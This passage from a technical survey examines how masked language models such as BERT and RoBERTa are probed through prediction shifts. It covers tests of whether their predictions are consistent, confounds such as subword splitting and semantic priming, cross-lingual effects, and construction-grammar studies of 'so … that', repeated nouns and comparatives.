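Jian and Reddy use the term "syntactic substitutability" for the idea that a grammatical link should remain when the words change. They average BERT's attention weights over up to ten replacements for each word, then find the tree with the largest total weight.

With ten replacements, UUAS rose slightly, from 55.7 to 57.6 on short *Wall Street Journal* sentences and from 44.3 to 46.4 on longer ones. Linking neighbouring words had already scored 53–54 on the same short sentences in the two studies of mutual information.

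The lead is much larger on sentences such as "The pilot that the minister likes cooks", where the substitution method found 79.5% of subject-verb links and Zhang and Hashimoto's conditional mutual information found 8.9%. Substitution accounts for only 8.4 points of that gap, since attention found 71.1% without any replacements. The scoring was also generous, because a link from the verb to "the" counted as correct if "the" belonged to the subject.

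Jian and Reddy also tested whether the choice of treebank makes a model's trees look worse than they are, a question raised by the "on Sunday" example from perturbed masking. They scored their trees for the longer sentences against a second scheme, which makes words like "on" the head of their phrase, and UUAS rose from 46.4 to 59.0. Part of this increase may come from the second scheme's shorter links. In the Denver sentence, linking each word to the next gets three of the six links right under the first scheme and four under the second. Comparing the trees with this baseline under both schemes would show how much of the increase reflects BERT's analysis.

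In another experiment, Jian and Reddy generated replacements without checking their part of speech. When they increased the number of replacements from three to five, the share of links between determiners and nouns that the method labelled correctly fell from 38.6% to 7.9%. English has few determiners, so BERT soon runs out of suitable replacements for a word like "the".

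## Whether a masked model's predictions are consistent enough to compare, 2022–2026

CPMI and related measures treat a shift in a model's predictions as information that one word gives about another. This assumes that the predictions come from a single joint distribution over sentences. BERT's training doesn't guarantee this, and several groups have measured how far its predictions depart from it. Editing the input also causes other errors, which can matter more in practice.

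### Testing for a joint distribution

Suppose two words are missing from "I prefer the ___ ___ through Denver", where the first can only be "morning" or "night" and the second can only be "flight" or "train". A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the four pairs.

| | flight | train |
|---|---|---|
| morning | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| night | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These four numbers determine what a model should predict when only one of the words is masked. If "flight" is visible, "morning" should get a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If "train" is visible, it should get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. When the second word is masked instead, "flight" should get 2/3 after "morning" and 1/4 after "night".

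A researcher usually has only the predictions and wants to know whether any joint distribution fits them. If one does, statisticians call the predictions compatible conditionals. Let a and b be the two words for the first position, and c and d the two for the second. Compatible predictions satisfy:

p(a|c)/p(b|c) × p(d|a)/p(c|a) × p(b|d)/p(a|d) × p(c|b)/p(d|b) = 1

This holds because each ratio of predictions equals a ratio of pair probabilities. For instance, p(a|c)/p(b|c) is the probability of the pair a, c divided by that of b, c. Multiplying all four ratios cancels the pair probabilities and leaves 1. With "morning", "night", "flight" and "train" as a, b, c and d, the product is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.333 = 1.

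If the model instead gives "flight" and "train" 0.5 each after "night", and its other predictions stay the same, the last ratio becomes 1 and the product becomes 3. Each prediction is still a valid distribution, but no joint distribution could produce all of them.

The product compares how much each word influences the other. In the first case, changing "train" to "flight" multiplies the odds of "morning" over "night" by 6, from 2/3 to 4. Changing "night" to "morning" also multiplies the odds of "flight" over "train" by 6, from 1/3 to 2. In the second case, the first factor is still 6 but the second is 2. Under a joint distribution, the two factors must be equal.

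### Predictions with both words masked

The product uses only predictions with one word masked. A shift caused by masking compares one of these with the prediction when both words are masked, so it also needs the condition from the derivation of mutual information, that the prediction with both words masked is a weighted average of the single-mask ones:

p(a) = p(c) · p(a|c) + p(d) · p(a|d)

In the example, "flight" and "train" each have a probability of 0.5, so "morning" should get 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the model gives it 0.7 instead, the single-mask predictions still pass the first test, but the shifts no longer measure shared information. The average shift at the first position, measured by KL divergence, is then 0.109 nats, about a quarter more than the two words' mutual information of 0.086 nats.

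### Why predictions can conflict

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting the numbers that can vary freely. In the example, the joint distribution has three, because its four probabilities must add up to 1. The model's four single-mask predictions have one each, which makes four. The product tests whether the extra number agrees with the other three.

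For a sentence with L positions and a vocabulary of |V| items, specifying the joint distribution takes |V|^L − 1 independent numbers. Specifying the single-mask predictions takes L × (|V|^L − |V|^(L−1)), which is almost L times as many. A model such as GPT-2 predicts each word from those before it, and specifying its predictions takes exactly as many independent numbers as the joint distribution. Its predictions therefore can't conflict, even before training.

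The count shows only that conflicts are possible. A masked model that had learned the true probabilities exactly would have none.

### How large the conflicts are

Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 7,431 sets of four word pairs. For the sentence "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", the pairs were "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Each set has eight probabilities of one word given the other. The researchers used seven of them to calculate the eighth, then compared the result with RoBERTa's own prediction. The absolute difference between the logarithms averaged about 0.8, so one probability was typically about 2.2 times the other. In one of their examples, the calculated probability was greater than 1.

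Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, used what they call a rectangle test. There are two ways to change "morning flight" into "night train" one word at a time, through "night flight" or through "morning train". At each step, they take the log probability of the new word minus that of the old one. The incompatibility, δ, is the total for one route minus the total for the other:

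δ = [ln p(b|c)/p(a|c) + ln p(d|b)/p(c|b)] − [ln p(d|a)/p(c|a) + ln p(b|d)/p(a|d)]

Apart from its sign, δ is the logarithm of the product above. It is zero when the predictions are compatible, and its absolute value is ln 3, or about 1.10, in the failing example. Young and colleagues' difference in log probabilities is the same quantity, so the results can go in one table.

| Model | Mean absolute δ, Sana and colleagues | Equivalent factor | Mean difference, Young and colleagues |
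|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.644 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| BERT large | 0.798 | 2.2 | Not tested |
| RoBERTa base | 0.705 | 2.0 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.735 | 2.1 | 0.792 |
| ModernBERT base | 0.753 | 2.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1 | Not tested |

Sana and colleagues took 300 random rectangles for each model, using passages from a collection of web text and replacement words from the model's 50 most likely candidates. The words in each pair could be any distance apart, whereas Young and colleagues used neighbouring words. This difference may explain why RoBERTa did slightly worse in the earlier study.

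Larger models don't seem to be reliably more consistent. In the rectangle test, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both did worse than the smaller ones, while Young and colleagues found that the larger RoBERTa was slightly more consistent. UL2, a newer kind of model with 20 billion parameters, was still inconsistent. When Young and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions with different parts of the text masked, two versions of the same question produced different answers 14% of the time.

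Sana and colleagues also found that δ tends to be larger for words that strongly affect each other's predictions. Some increase is unavoidable, because δ is always zero when neither word affects the other. Even so, the conflicts are concentrated in the word pairs with large shifts, which researchers care about most. A δ of 0.7 would be a serious problem for an effect of about the same size but a minor one for an effect ten times larger.

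### Conflicts compared with the shifts themselves

In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) studied how to turn BERT into a proper joint model. They masked pairs of words in 1,000 examples from each of two data sets, SNLI (short everyday sentences) and XSUM (news summaries). They first tried a formula that recovers the exact joint distribution when BERT's single-mask predictions are compatible. The resulting distribution didn't reproduce those predictions, which is evidence that they are incompatible.

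They then used an algorithm that looks for the joint distribution whose single-mask predictions are closest to BERT's. The KL divergence between BERT's predictions and those of this joint distribution indicates how much BERT's predictions would have to change to become compatible. Torroba Hennigen and Kim also report the KL divergence between BERT's predictions with one word masked and with both masked, which is an ordinary prediction shift. The table gives both divergences, averaged over the words that actually occur in the sentences.

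| Text and word pairs | Shift, BERT base | Repair, BERT base | Shift, BERT large | Repair, BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, random pairs | 0.547 | 0.085 | 0.787 | 0.097 |
| SNLI, neighbours | 1.876 | 0.181 | 2.463 | 0.173 |
| XSUM, random pairs | 0.227 | 0.044 | 0.413 | 0.042 |
| XSUM, neighbours | 2.128 | 0.143 | 3.276 | 0.126 |

The repair is between 4% and 19% of the shift, so on average the shift is much larger than the inconsistency in the single-mask predictions. The comparison is rough, because the algorithm gives every vocabulary item equal weight, and another joint distribution might be closer for the words that occur. The comparison also doesn't test the predictions with both words masked.

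Repairing the predictions isn't practical for most studies, since each pair of words took over 28,000 runs of the model. The 21 pairs in a seven-word sentence would take about 590,000. The repair also didn't always help. On neighbouring words, BERT base's perplexity for single masked words (lower is better) fell from 13.8 to 13.3 in SNLI but rose from 4.9 to 5.3 in XSUM.

### Filling two gaps in either order

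Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, tested predictions with both words masked. A model can find the probability of "morning flight" by predicting "morning" with both words masked and then "flight" with "morning" visible, or by starting with "flight". The two orders should give the same result:

p(a) · p(c|a) = p(c) · p(a|c)

Wagner and colleagues' discrepancy is the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Dividing both sides by p(a) · p(c) shows that it is also the difference between the CPMI scores in the two directions.

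One study tested seven masked models on pairs of neighbouring words from Wikipedia and from news articles published after the models' training. The median discrepancy was close to zero, but individual pairs varied widely. For all seven models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the discrepancies were centred on zero, but with tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, such a test can detect a bias too small to matter.

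The wide variation is the greater concern, because the CPMI score for one pair of words may depend heavily on the direction in which it is calculated. Errors that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative should matter less in an average over many sentences. This fits Hoover and colleagues' finding that using only one direction made little difference to the accuracy of their trees.

Autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right, were also inconsistent in this test. When Wagner and colleagues prompted Llama 2 and Flan-T5 to fill in missing words, the models' median discrepancies were further from zero than those of the masked models. GPT-2's perfect score in the rectangle test comes from calculating the probability of whole sentences, and that consistency doesn't carry over to prompts that ask for a missing word. Wagner and colleagues also point out that consistent predictions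 aren't necessarily accurate. A model that always gave the same prediction, whatever the sentence, would pass every test here.

### What an inconsistent model can still show

A prediction shift describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions fit a joint distribution. If masking "Denver" changes BERT's prediction at "flight", then "Denver" affects that prediction. Perturbed masking and NDD rely only on such effects. The impact matrix records the effect of "Denver" on "flight" separately from the effect of "flight" on "Denver", so the two don't have to match.

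We need the joint distribution only if we interpret the shift as information that the two words share. CPMI depends on this interpretation, as do Kajikawa and colleagues' estimates of memory load and Zhang and Hashimoto's estimates of mutual information. If BERT's predictions at two positions are incompatible, the word pairs that Zhang and Hashimoto sample still follow some distribution, but that distribution can't match the predictions at both positions.

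A claim that BERT has learned a relation between two words is stronger if each word affects the model's prediction of the other. If "Denver" strongly affects the prediction of "flight" but the reverse effect is close to zero, the researcher needs to explain why, for instance by showing that one of the words was already easy to predict.

### Unusual input

Even a perfectly consistent model could give misleading shifts if the edited sentence is unlike anything in its training data. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking more words in a text moved BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors for it further from those of ordinary texts. Masking a couple of words had a fairly small effect in a data set with long texts.

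The risk is therefore greater for short test sentences. Masking two words in a seven-word sentence hides 29% of it, about twice the rate in BERT's training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that studies rarely address the problem, and proposes using models that support masked input. BERT already supports it to some extent, because it was trained on masked text. Deleting words is riskier, because nothing in the input shows that a word is missing.

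Wagner and colleagues found that the discrepancies between the two orders were larger and more variable on artificial examples than on natural text, and they conclude that models are less consistent on unlikely text. An edit that leaves an unlikely sentence, such as "I prefer the morning Denver", may therefore also make the shift harder to interpret as information.

### Words in several pieces

As the "souvenir" example showed, the visible pieces of a split word can reveal the masked piece. How often this problem arises depends on the text. Kauf and Ivanova found that BERT's vocabulary split 8% of the words in two general English collections, less than half the rate in their simple test sentences. RoBERTa's vocabulary split about a quarter.

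Masking every piece of a word stops this leak but creates a smaller one, because the number of masks shows how many pieces the missing word has. With three masks in a row, the model can't predict "gift", which is a single item in the vocabulary. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge this limit on the possible alternatives and suggest that future methods could adjust for it. The limit also affects shifts, because an edit that could move probability towards "gift" with one mask can't do so with three.

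*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) instead scores each token once with a single mask and once with six masks in a row, then reports the better result for each task. The paper says that a single mask can make split words look too unlikely, the opposite of what Kauf and Ivanova found. Choosing the better result for each task may be reasonable when comparing models on a benchmark, but in a study of shifts it would let the researcher pick the setting that supports the hypothesis, so it would be better to report both.

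Replacing a word can cause a similar problem. If a researcher replaces "Denver", which is one token, with a three-token name, every later word moves two places along, and some of the shift in the model's predictions may come from the new positions.

### Related words with no grammatical link

People recognize a word such as "pilot" faster if they have just seen a related word such as "airplane", an effect called semantic priming. In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested whether related words affect BERT similarly. They gave it inputs such as "airplane. I want to become a ___" and compared the probability of "pilot" with its probability when the first word was "table". The full stop separates the first word from the sentence, so "airplane" and "pilot" have no grammatical link.

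Their measure, called facilitation, is the gain in log probability from the related word R compared with the unrelated word U, for a target word T in a context C:

F = log₂ p(T | R, C) − log₂ p(T | U, C)

Comparing two words in the same position controls for the effect of adding any word before the sentence. Misra and colleagues used 2,112 sets of words that had shown priming in people, each with 11 contexts. The contexts ranged from those where almost any word could fit to those where BERT gave one word nearly all the probability.

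Related words made the target more likely, especially in contexts that gave little other information. In those contexts, synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, such as "bed" and "sofa", had the largest effects. A prediction shift can therefore be large even when the two words are in separate sentences. This directly supports the suspicion that "flight" and "Denver" may affect each other merely because they often occur together.

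In contexts where one word was very likely, a related word often lowered that word's probability. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated word "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five predictions, so its probability was about 0.03 at most. In another example, "drawing" reduced the probability of "painting" from 0.79 to 0.10, mostly because BERT predicted "drawing" instead.

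Measures such as KL divergence would be large for both changes, even though one word made the other less likely. CPMI would at least be negative for both.

### Comparing languages

The same edit can remove different information in different languages. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues studied this in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (2023), using 247 tasks across 42 languages, such as identifying a noun's case or a verb's tense. They masked or reordered parts of each sentence and measured the accuracy of a small probe trained on the model's vectors, so their results concern those vectors, not the model's predicted words.

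With multilingual BERT, masking the target word reduced average accuracy from 90.4% to 75.8%, while shuffling the other words reduced it to 84.6%. The effects varied widely by language. In Uralic languages such as Finnish and Hungarian, shuffling had almost no effect, but masking the target reduced accuracy by over 20%, because the word's ending usually shows its case. The pattern was reversed in Hindi and Urdu, where the word after a proper noun provided over 70% of the information about the noun's case and the noun itself provided almost none. Masking that next word would remove the main grammatical clue in Hindi but might remove very little in Finnish.

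Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested masked-word prediction directly in multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, using about 300 sentences in each of five languages. One of their edits swapped each head in the dependency tree with one of its dependents. The table shows how much of the original accuracy this removed.

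| Language | Words that moved | Accuracy lost, mBERT | Accuracy lost, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.9% | 45.6% | 50.4% |
| English | 45.5% | 72.5% | 73.9% |
| Spanish | 45.2% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Chinese | 47.8% | 70.1% | 66.2% |
| Russian | 57.0% | 77.1% | 73.3% |

Feldman and colleagues suggest that German loses less because its word endings and function words give the model other clues. But the edit also moved the fewest words in German, which could explain much of the difference. They warn that the size of the change varies between conditions and that scrambling makes sentences ungrammatical as well as reordering them.

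A second experiment replaced every word with its dictionary form, which had almost no effect in Chinese. The edit changed only 0.7% of Chinese words, compared with 55.5% of Russian ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the models use Chinese grammar.

mBERT and XLM-R gave similar relative losses but very different accuracy on the original sentences. In German, mBERT predicted 14.3% of the words correctly and XLM-R 33.8%. In Chinese, mBERT did better, with 44.3% against 32.5%. Differences in vocabulary and in the amount of training text probably contribute, so a ranking of languages from one model may not hold for another.

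Low accuracy can also hide an effect. In Turkish, both models rarely predicted the right word even in the original sentences, partly because Turkish words often split into many pieces. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so a small drop wouldn't show that they handle the edit well. Measuring changes in the whole predicted distribution would avoid some of this problem, but Feldman and colleagues didn't store the distributions.

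### Checks for a careful study

Most of these errors can be tested without much extra work.

| Source of error | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions don't fit a joint distribution | Calculate δ for a sample of the word pairs in the study, and compare CPMI in both directions | The disagreement is about as large as the effect |
| Unusual input | Repeat the test with masking, deletion and several replacements, and put short sentences in longer passages | Only one kind of edit gives the result |
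| Split words | Repeat the test on words with a single piece, and use replacements with the same number of pieces | The effect disappears for unsplit words |
| Related words | Put the edited word before the sentence, followed by a full stop, and compare it with an unrelated word there | The word has nearly the same effect from outside the sentence |
| Differences between languages | Use at least two models, and report the original accuracy and how much each edit changes | The order of the languages depends on the model |

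For "flight" and "Denver", the test for related words could use the sentence "I prefer the morning ___ through ___". The researcher would put either "Denver." or "Butter." in front of the sentence and compare the model's predictions for the first gap. If "Denver." raises the probability of "flight" almost as much as "Denver" does in the second gap, association can explain most of the shift. The comparison is imperfect because moving the word also changes its distance from the first gap.

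Artificial languages allow a more complete test. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) shows how to calculate the exact probability of a masked word in text generated by a known grammar with a probability for each rule. A researcher could calculate the correct shift for each edit, then compare it with the shift in the predictions of a model trained on that text. Any difference would come from the model or the procedure.

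None of these checks would detect a relation hidden by a redundant cue, which requires editing several words, separately and together.

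## Grammatical constructions seen through prediction shifts, 2025–2026

Most of the experiments so far compare prediction shifts with the links and phrases in a syntax tree, but some of what English speakers know about grammar is hard to represent in a tree. For example, they know that "the more, the merrier" means that one quantity rises with another, and that "day after day" requires the same noun twice. Linguists call such patterns constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning. A construction may be a fixed idiom like "kick the bucket" or a pattern with open slots.

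According to construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, people learn constructions from their experience of language. If so, the distribution of words in text should contain evidence of them. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) looked for this evidence in RoBERTa's predictions. They used the model as a stand-in for the distribution of English text, not for a person learning English. Linguists had already counted which words fill which slots in large collections of text, but counts can't show how the likely words in a slot would change if another word were missing. With a masked language model, a researcher can mask the other word and see how the predictions change.

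### Global and local affinity

Rozner and colleagues define two measures. The global affinity of a word is the probability that the model gives it when only that word is masked:

G(i) = p(w_i | s∖{i})

Here s∖{i} is the sentence with word i masked. Local affinity is the effect of word j on the prediction at position i:

a(i, j) = JS( P_i(s∖{i}), P_i(s∖{i, j}) )

P_i is the predicted distribution at position i, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

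Only local affinity measures a prediction shift. Global affinity is a single measurement, so it can show that a word is predictable but not which part of the sentence makes it so. Local affinity uses the same pairs of masks as perturbed masking but compares whole distributions instead.

The experiments use the larger RoBERTa model. They use only words that are single items in its vocabulary, so that the pieces of a split word cannot leak information about each other.

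### Three meanings of "so … that"

The main test concerns three constructions that look alike. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues had collected examples of them from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews for *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models …* (2024).

| Construction | Example | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | It was so big that it fell over. | Its size made it fall |
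| Affective | I was so happy that I was freed. | Being freed made me happy |
| Epistemic | I was so certain that I saw you. | Neither caused the other |

Only the causal excess construction, where the adjective describes the cause of what follows "that", requires "so". "It was so big that it fell over" becomes ungrammatical without "so", while "I was happy that I was freed" is fine. Adjectives like "happy" can also appear in causal excess. "I was so happy that I cried" means that the happiness caused the crying, and removing "so" changes the meaning to the crying causing the happiness.

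Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell the constructions apart using vectors from Llama 2 and ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. No adjective appeared in both training and testing, so the classifiers couldn't memorize which adjectives go with which construction. The classifiers separated causal excess from the other two with 68% to 87% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether sentences like "I was so happy that I cried" imply "I was happy that I cried". The first doesn't imply the second, but the models got fewer than 10% of these questions right.

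Rozner and colleagues reasoned that if RoBERTa distinguishes the constructions, it should give "so" a much higher probability in causal excess, because words like "very" can replace it in the other two. They masked "so" and recorded its probability. A threshold of 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly (98.2%), with no training. All five errors were causal-excess sentences in which "so" had a low probability, such as "I was so confident that I made changes on my own."

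In some of these sentences, grammar alone determines the missing word. For example, only a word like "so" fits in "It was ___ big that it fell over". "I was ___ happy that I cried" is harder, because "very" is also grammatical but would make the crying a reason for the happiness. To give "so" a higher probability than "very", the model has to treat crying as more likely to result from happiness than to cause it.

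The original data set has only 101 sentences with adjectives like "big", so at least 82 of the 183 causal-excess sentences must be of the harder kind. Even if all five errors were among those 82, RoBERTa would have got about 94% of them right.

### Labels, thresholds and the comparison with probes

The threshold's classifications originally differed from the labels on 11 sentences. Rozner and colleagues relabelled three of them and left out three more as unclear or invalid. For example, "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy" was labelled affective, although the humour clearly led to the purchase. The corrections look reasonable, but Rozner and colleagues describe reviewing only the 11 mismatched sentences, which can only raise the score. Counting all 11 as errors would still give a score of about 96%, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

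They also chose the threshold on the sentences they tested. This choice matters little because any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 separates the groups almost perfectly. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, later repeated the test without a threshold on 288 sentences with the corrected labels. The AUC, where guessing scores 50%, was 99.4% for the larger RoBERTa and 96.0% for the smaller BERT.

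The comparison with the trained classifiers is less secure, because the two studies used different models and mixtures of sentences. Zhou and colleagues tested adjectives like "big" separately, while Rozner and colleagues included them with the rest. Llama 2 also reads from left to right, whereas RoBERTa reads the whole sentence before it predicts "so". Llama 2's vector for an adjective therefore contains nothing about the "that" clause after it, which probably explains why the classifiers that used only this vector had the lowest scores, at about 68%.

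The classifiers needed labelled sentences, whereas global affinity needed a linguist to identify "so" as the word to mask. The test therefore shows that RoBERTa's predictions contain the distinction, but not that someone could discover the construction this way.

### Which "that" belongs to "so"

A second experiment uses local affinity. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", the first "that" introduces the reason for the excitement and the second introduces its result. Because only the result clause requires "so", masking the second "that" should change the prediction at "so" more than masking the first.

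Rozner and colleagues built 31 sentences with several "that" clauses, mostly by adding clauses to existing examples. In all 31, "so" had its highest local affinity with the "that" of the result clause. In one sentence with five "that" clauses, this affinity was over 100 times as large as any other.

Guessing between two clauses each time would get all 31 right about once in two billion attempts. But always choosing the last "that" might also do well, since the result clause comes last in sentences like the one about Mom. Rozner and colleagues don't report how often this rule would be correct. The follow-up adds to the concern, because two small models that did slightly worse than chance at separating the three constructions still chose the right "that" in 68% and 71% of the sentences.

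Rozner and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model captures the causal meaning. It is better evidence that the model connects "so" with the clause that requires it, possibly across a long distance, since a model could learn this connection without representing that the excitement caused the telling.

### Separating "happy" from "certain"

No single word distinguishes the affective construction from the epistemic one, so Rozner and colleagues compared patterns of affinity. They recorded 49 values for each sentence, using seven positions such as the two verbs, "so", the adjective and "that". A two-dimensional plot based on all 49 didn't separate the constructions. They then averaged each value by construction, picked the five whose averages differed most, and made a new plot in which a line could divide the two groups.

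This is weak evidence. There were only 26 affective and 14 epistemic sentences, and Rozner and colleagues used the labels of these same sentences to choose the five values. With 49 values and 40 sentences, some values would differ noticeably between the groups by chance. They also settled on five after trying other numbers. Plots with two or three values didn't separate the groups, and six worked less well than five. A fairer test would choose the values on some sentences and test them on others. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would also help, by showing how often it separates the sentences by chance.

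Rozner and colleagues also questioned whether the earlier classifiers had detected the construction or only the type of adjective. They suggest that affinity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the adjective's identity. But the adjective remains in the input when the model predicts the other words, so the choice between "certain" and "happy" can still affect those predictions. One of the largest differences was in the probability of "that", which could easily depend on the adjective.

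### Repeated nouns, comparatives and idioms

Phrases like "day after day" are a good test of whether a model has learned an abstract pattern, because almost any noun can appear in them if it is repeated. Rozner and colleagues had GPT-4 write sentences with 100 nouns and four prepositions. One of them then rated the sentences without seeing the scores, which left 162 natural ones. RoBERTa usually gave a high probability to either noun when the other was visible, especially with "upon" and "after". It sometimes failed to follow the pattern. In "automation after automation", it gave the correct second noun a probability of only 1.7% and ranked dates such as "1950" higher.

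In the first set of sentences, "by" and "to" had lower scores. Rozner and colleagues connected this with linguists' view that the pattern is less productive with "to", but only seven of the sentences used that preposition. The follow-up had 52 sentences with "to", and RoBERTa averaged 94% on them, compared with 95% for "upon", 83% for "after" and 73% for "by". The earlier difference for "to" may therefore have come from the small sample.

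Scivetti and Schneider (2025) reached a compatible conclusion by training probes on BERT's vectors. The probes could distinguish these phrases from similar-looking ones and tell some of their meanings apart.

Comparative correlatives, such as "the more, the merrier", have a slot for a comparative word. Rozner and colleagues masked 99 such words. For each one, they took the most likely candidates until these covered 98% of the probability, then calculated the share that were comparatives. The share was at least 99% in every case except one, in "The higher up the nicer!", where it was 86%.

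This score is close to perfect, but the program that identified comparatives saw the whole sentence, so it may have labelled some words as comparative because of their position. Also, according to the follow-up, two or three words on average make up 80% of RoBERTa's prediction in these slots, so much of the score could come from a strong preference for a few words like "more" rather than for comparatives in general.

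The results for idioms were much weaker. In a collection of about 50,000 sentences, expressions like "nuts and bolts" are labeled as literal (hardware) or figurative (practical details). Global affinity separated the two uses with an AUC of 0.71, or 0.69 when short words and short sentences were included. This makes sense, because once "nuts and" is visible, "bolts" is easy to predict in either sense.

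### "Hammer" and "Green Day"

Rozner and colleagues also give examples in which affinity is misleading. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", RoBERTa predicts "hardware" with a probability of 0.92, mostly because of "hammer". The two words are related in meaning, like "airplane" and "pilot" in the priming experiments, but they don't belong to any construction. High affinity, global or local, is therefore not enough to show that a construction is present.

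A low affinity doesn't show that a construction is absent. The words of the rock band name "Green Day" are fixed, but RoBERTa can predict them only if something in the sentence points to music. In "My favorite band is Green Day", the word "band" does this, and the local affinities between "band" and the name are visible. In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", they seem to disappear, because "band" and "concert" are each a sufficient cue, so masking only one of them hardly affects the prediction.

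The same redundancy can hide the effect of "two" in "the two dogs were barking". It affects any method that masks one cue at a time, including perturbed masking and CPMI.

### Masking several words at once

The remedy is to mask the cues separately and then together. Let d(band) be the fall in the probability of "Green" when "band" is masked, and define d(concert) and d(both) in the same way. The interaction between the cues is:

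I = d(both) − d(band) − d(concert)

In these invented cases, the probability of "Green" is 0.90 with both cues visible and 0.10 with neither.

| How the cues work | d(band) | d(concert) | d(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | +0.75 |
| Both are needed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |

Masking one word at a time gives only the first two numbers in each row. This makes redundant cues look irrelevant, and it counts the same effect twice when the model needs both cues. The third number distinguishes these two cases. Its exact value depends on the scale, because contributions that add up in log odds don't add up in probability, but an effect as large as the one in the first row would be clear on either scale.

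A sentiment experiment in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) shows the same distinctions. The words in "horribly bad" were largely redundant for the model, since each signals a negative opinion. The words in "not bad" had a strong joint effect that neither has alone. In "really bad", the negative effect came from "bad".

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests whether such methods can find redundancy that researchers have planted. The training data for a text classifier contained invented tokens, including two that were each enough to determine the answer. A method that compares the effects of a pair of words across many sets of other masked words sorted the planted cases with an F1 score of 0.90, while a competing method scored 0.30. The results support conclusions only about redundant cues, because the classifier mostly didn't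 respond as planned to the other planted tokens.

Masking every set of words becomes impractical as sentences get longer. A ten-word sentence has 1,023 sets, and a 20-word sentence has over a million. *SPEX* (2025) estimates important interactions from a sample of masks. On long inputs, it outperformed every method that scores each part of the text separately.

A linguist with a particular hypothesis can test far fewer sets of masked words, perhaps two or three suspected cues masked alone and together. Each extra mask makes the input less like normal text, so it helps to put short sentences in a longer passage. Control words are also necessary, because masking any two words removes more information than masking one.

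Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, change the model instead of masking the cues. They train it briefly on one example, such as "A duck quacks" with "glam" in place of "duck", and then measure whether "glam" also becomes more likely in place of "duck" in other sentences. If the change spreads mainly to sentences where "duck" means the animal, and less to those where it means the food or the action, the model presumably represents these senses differently.

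They applied the same method to the two uses of "-er" in "teacher" and "taller". It separated them with an AUC of 0.89 in the larger RoBERTa and only 0.52 in an untrained version, so the procedure itself doesn't seem to create the distinction. Simpler methods were sometimes more accurate, though. Comparing hidden vectors from the best layer gave slightly higher scores for both sizes of RoBERTa.

### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

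RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words, while children probably hear fewer than 100 million by age 13, so its success is weak evidence about whether a child could learn constructions from word distributions alone. In the follow-up to the affinity study, Rozner and colleagues tested eight models from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition that limits training to 100 million or 10 million words. GPT-BERT, which learns to fill in masked words and to predict the next word, won both categories.

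This table compares RoBERTa with both versions of GPT-BERT and with the lowest-ranked of the eight models. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | RoBERTa, larger version | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | Lowest-ranked, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess against the other two (AUC) | 99.4 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 41.1 |
| Correct "that" for "so" | 100.0 | 93.5 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
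| Comparative words in the comparative slot | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 30.7 |
| Repeated noun with "upon" | 94.4 | 81.3 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| "Alone" in "let alone" | 99.6 | 94.2 | 53.2 | 0.2 |
| "Less" in "much less" | 99.1 | 52.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Figurative against literal idioms (AUC) | 69.2 | 55.3 | 41.7 | 36.6 |

The result for repeated nouns is the strongest evidence of generalization. None of the phrases in that test occurred in GPT-BERT's 100 million words of training text, but the model gave the repeated noun an average probability of 81%. It can't have memorized those phrases, so it must have learned something about the pattern.

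The gap between "let alone" and "much less" is more surprising, because they mean nearly the same thing and "much less" occurs more often in the training text (765 times versus 439). Most occurrences of "much less" are ordinary comparisons, as in "John worked much less than Mary". Rozner and colleagues used RoBERTa to estimate that only about 100 were examples of the construction. A construction may be hard to learn if its words usually appear together in other uses.

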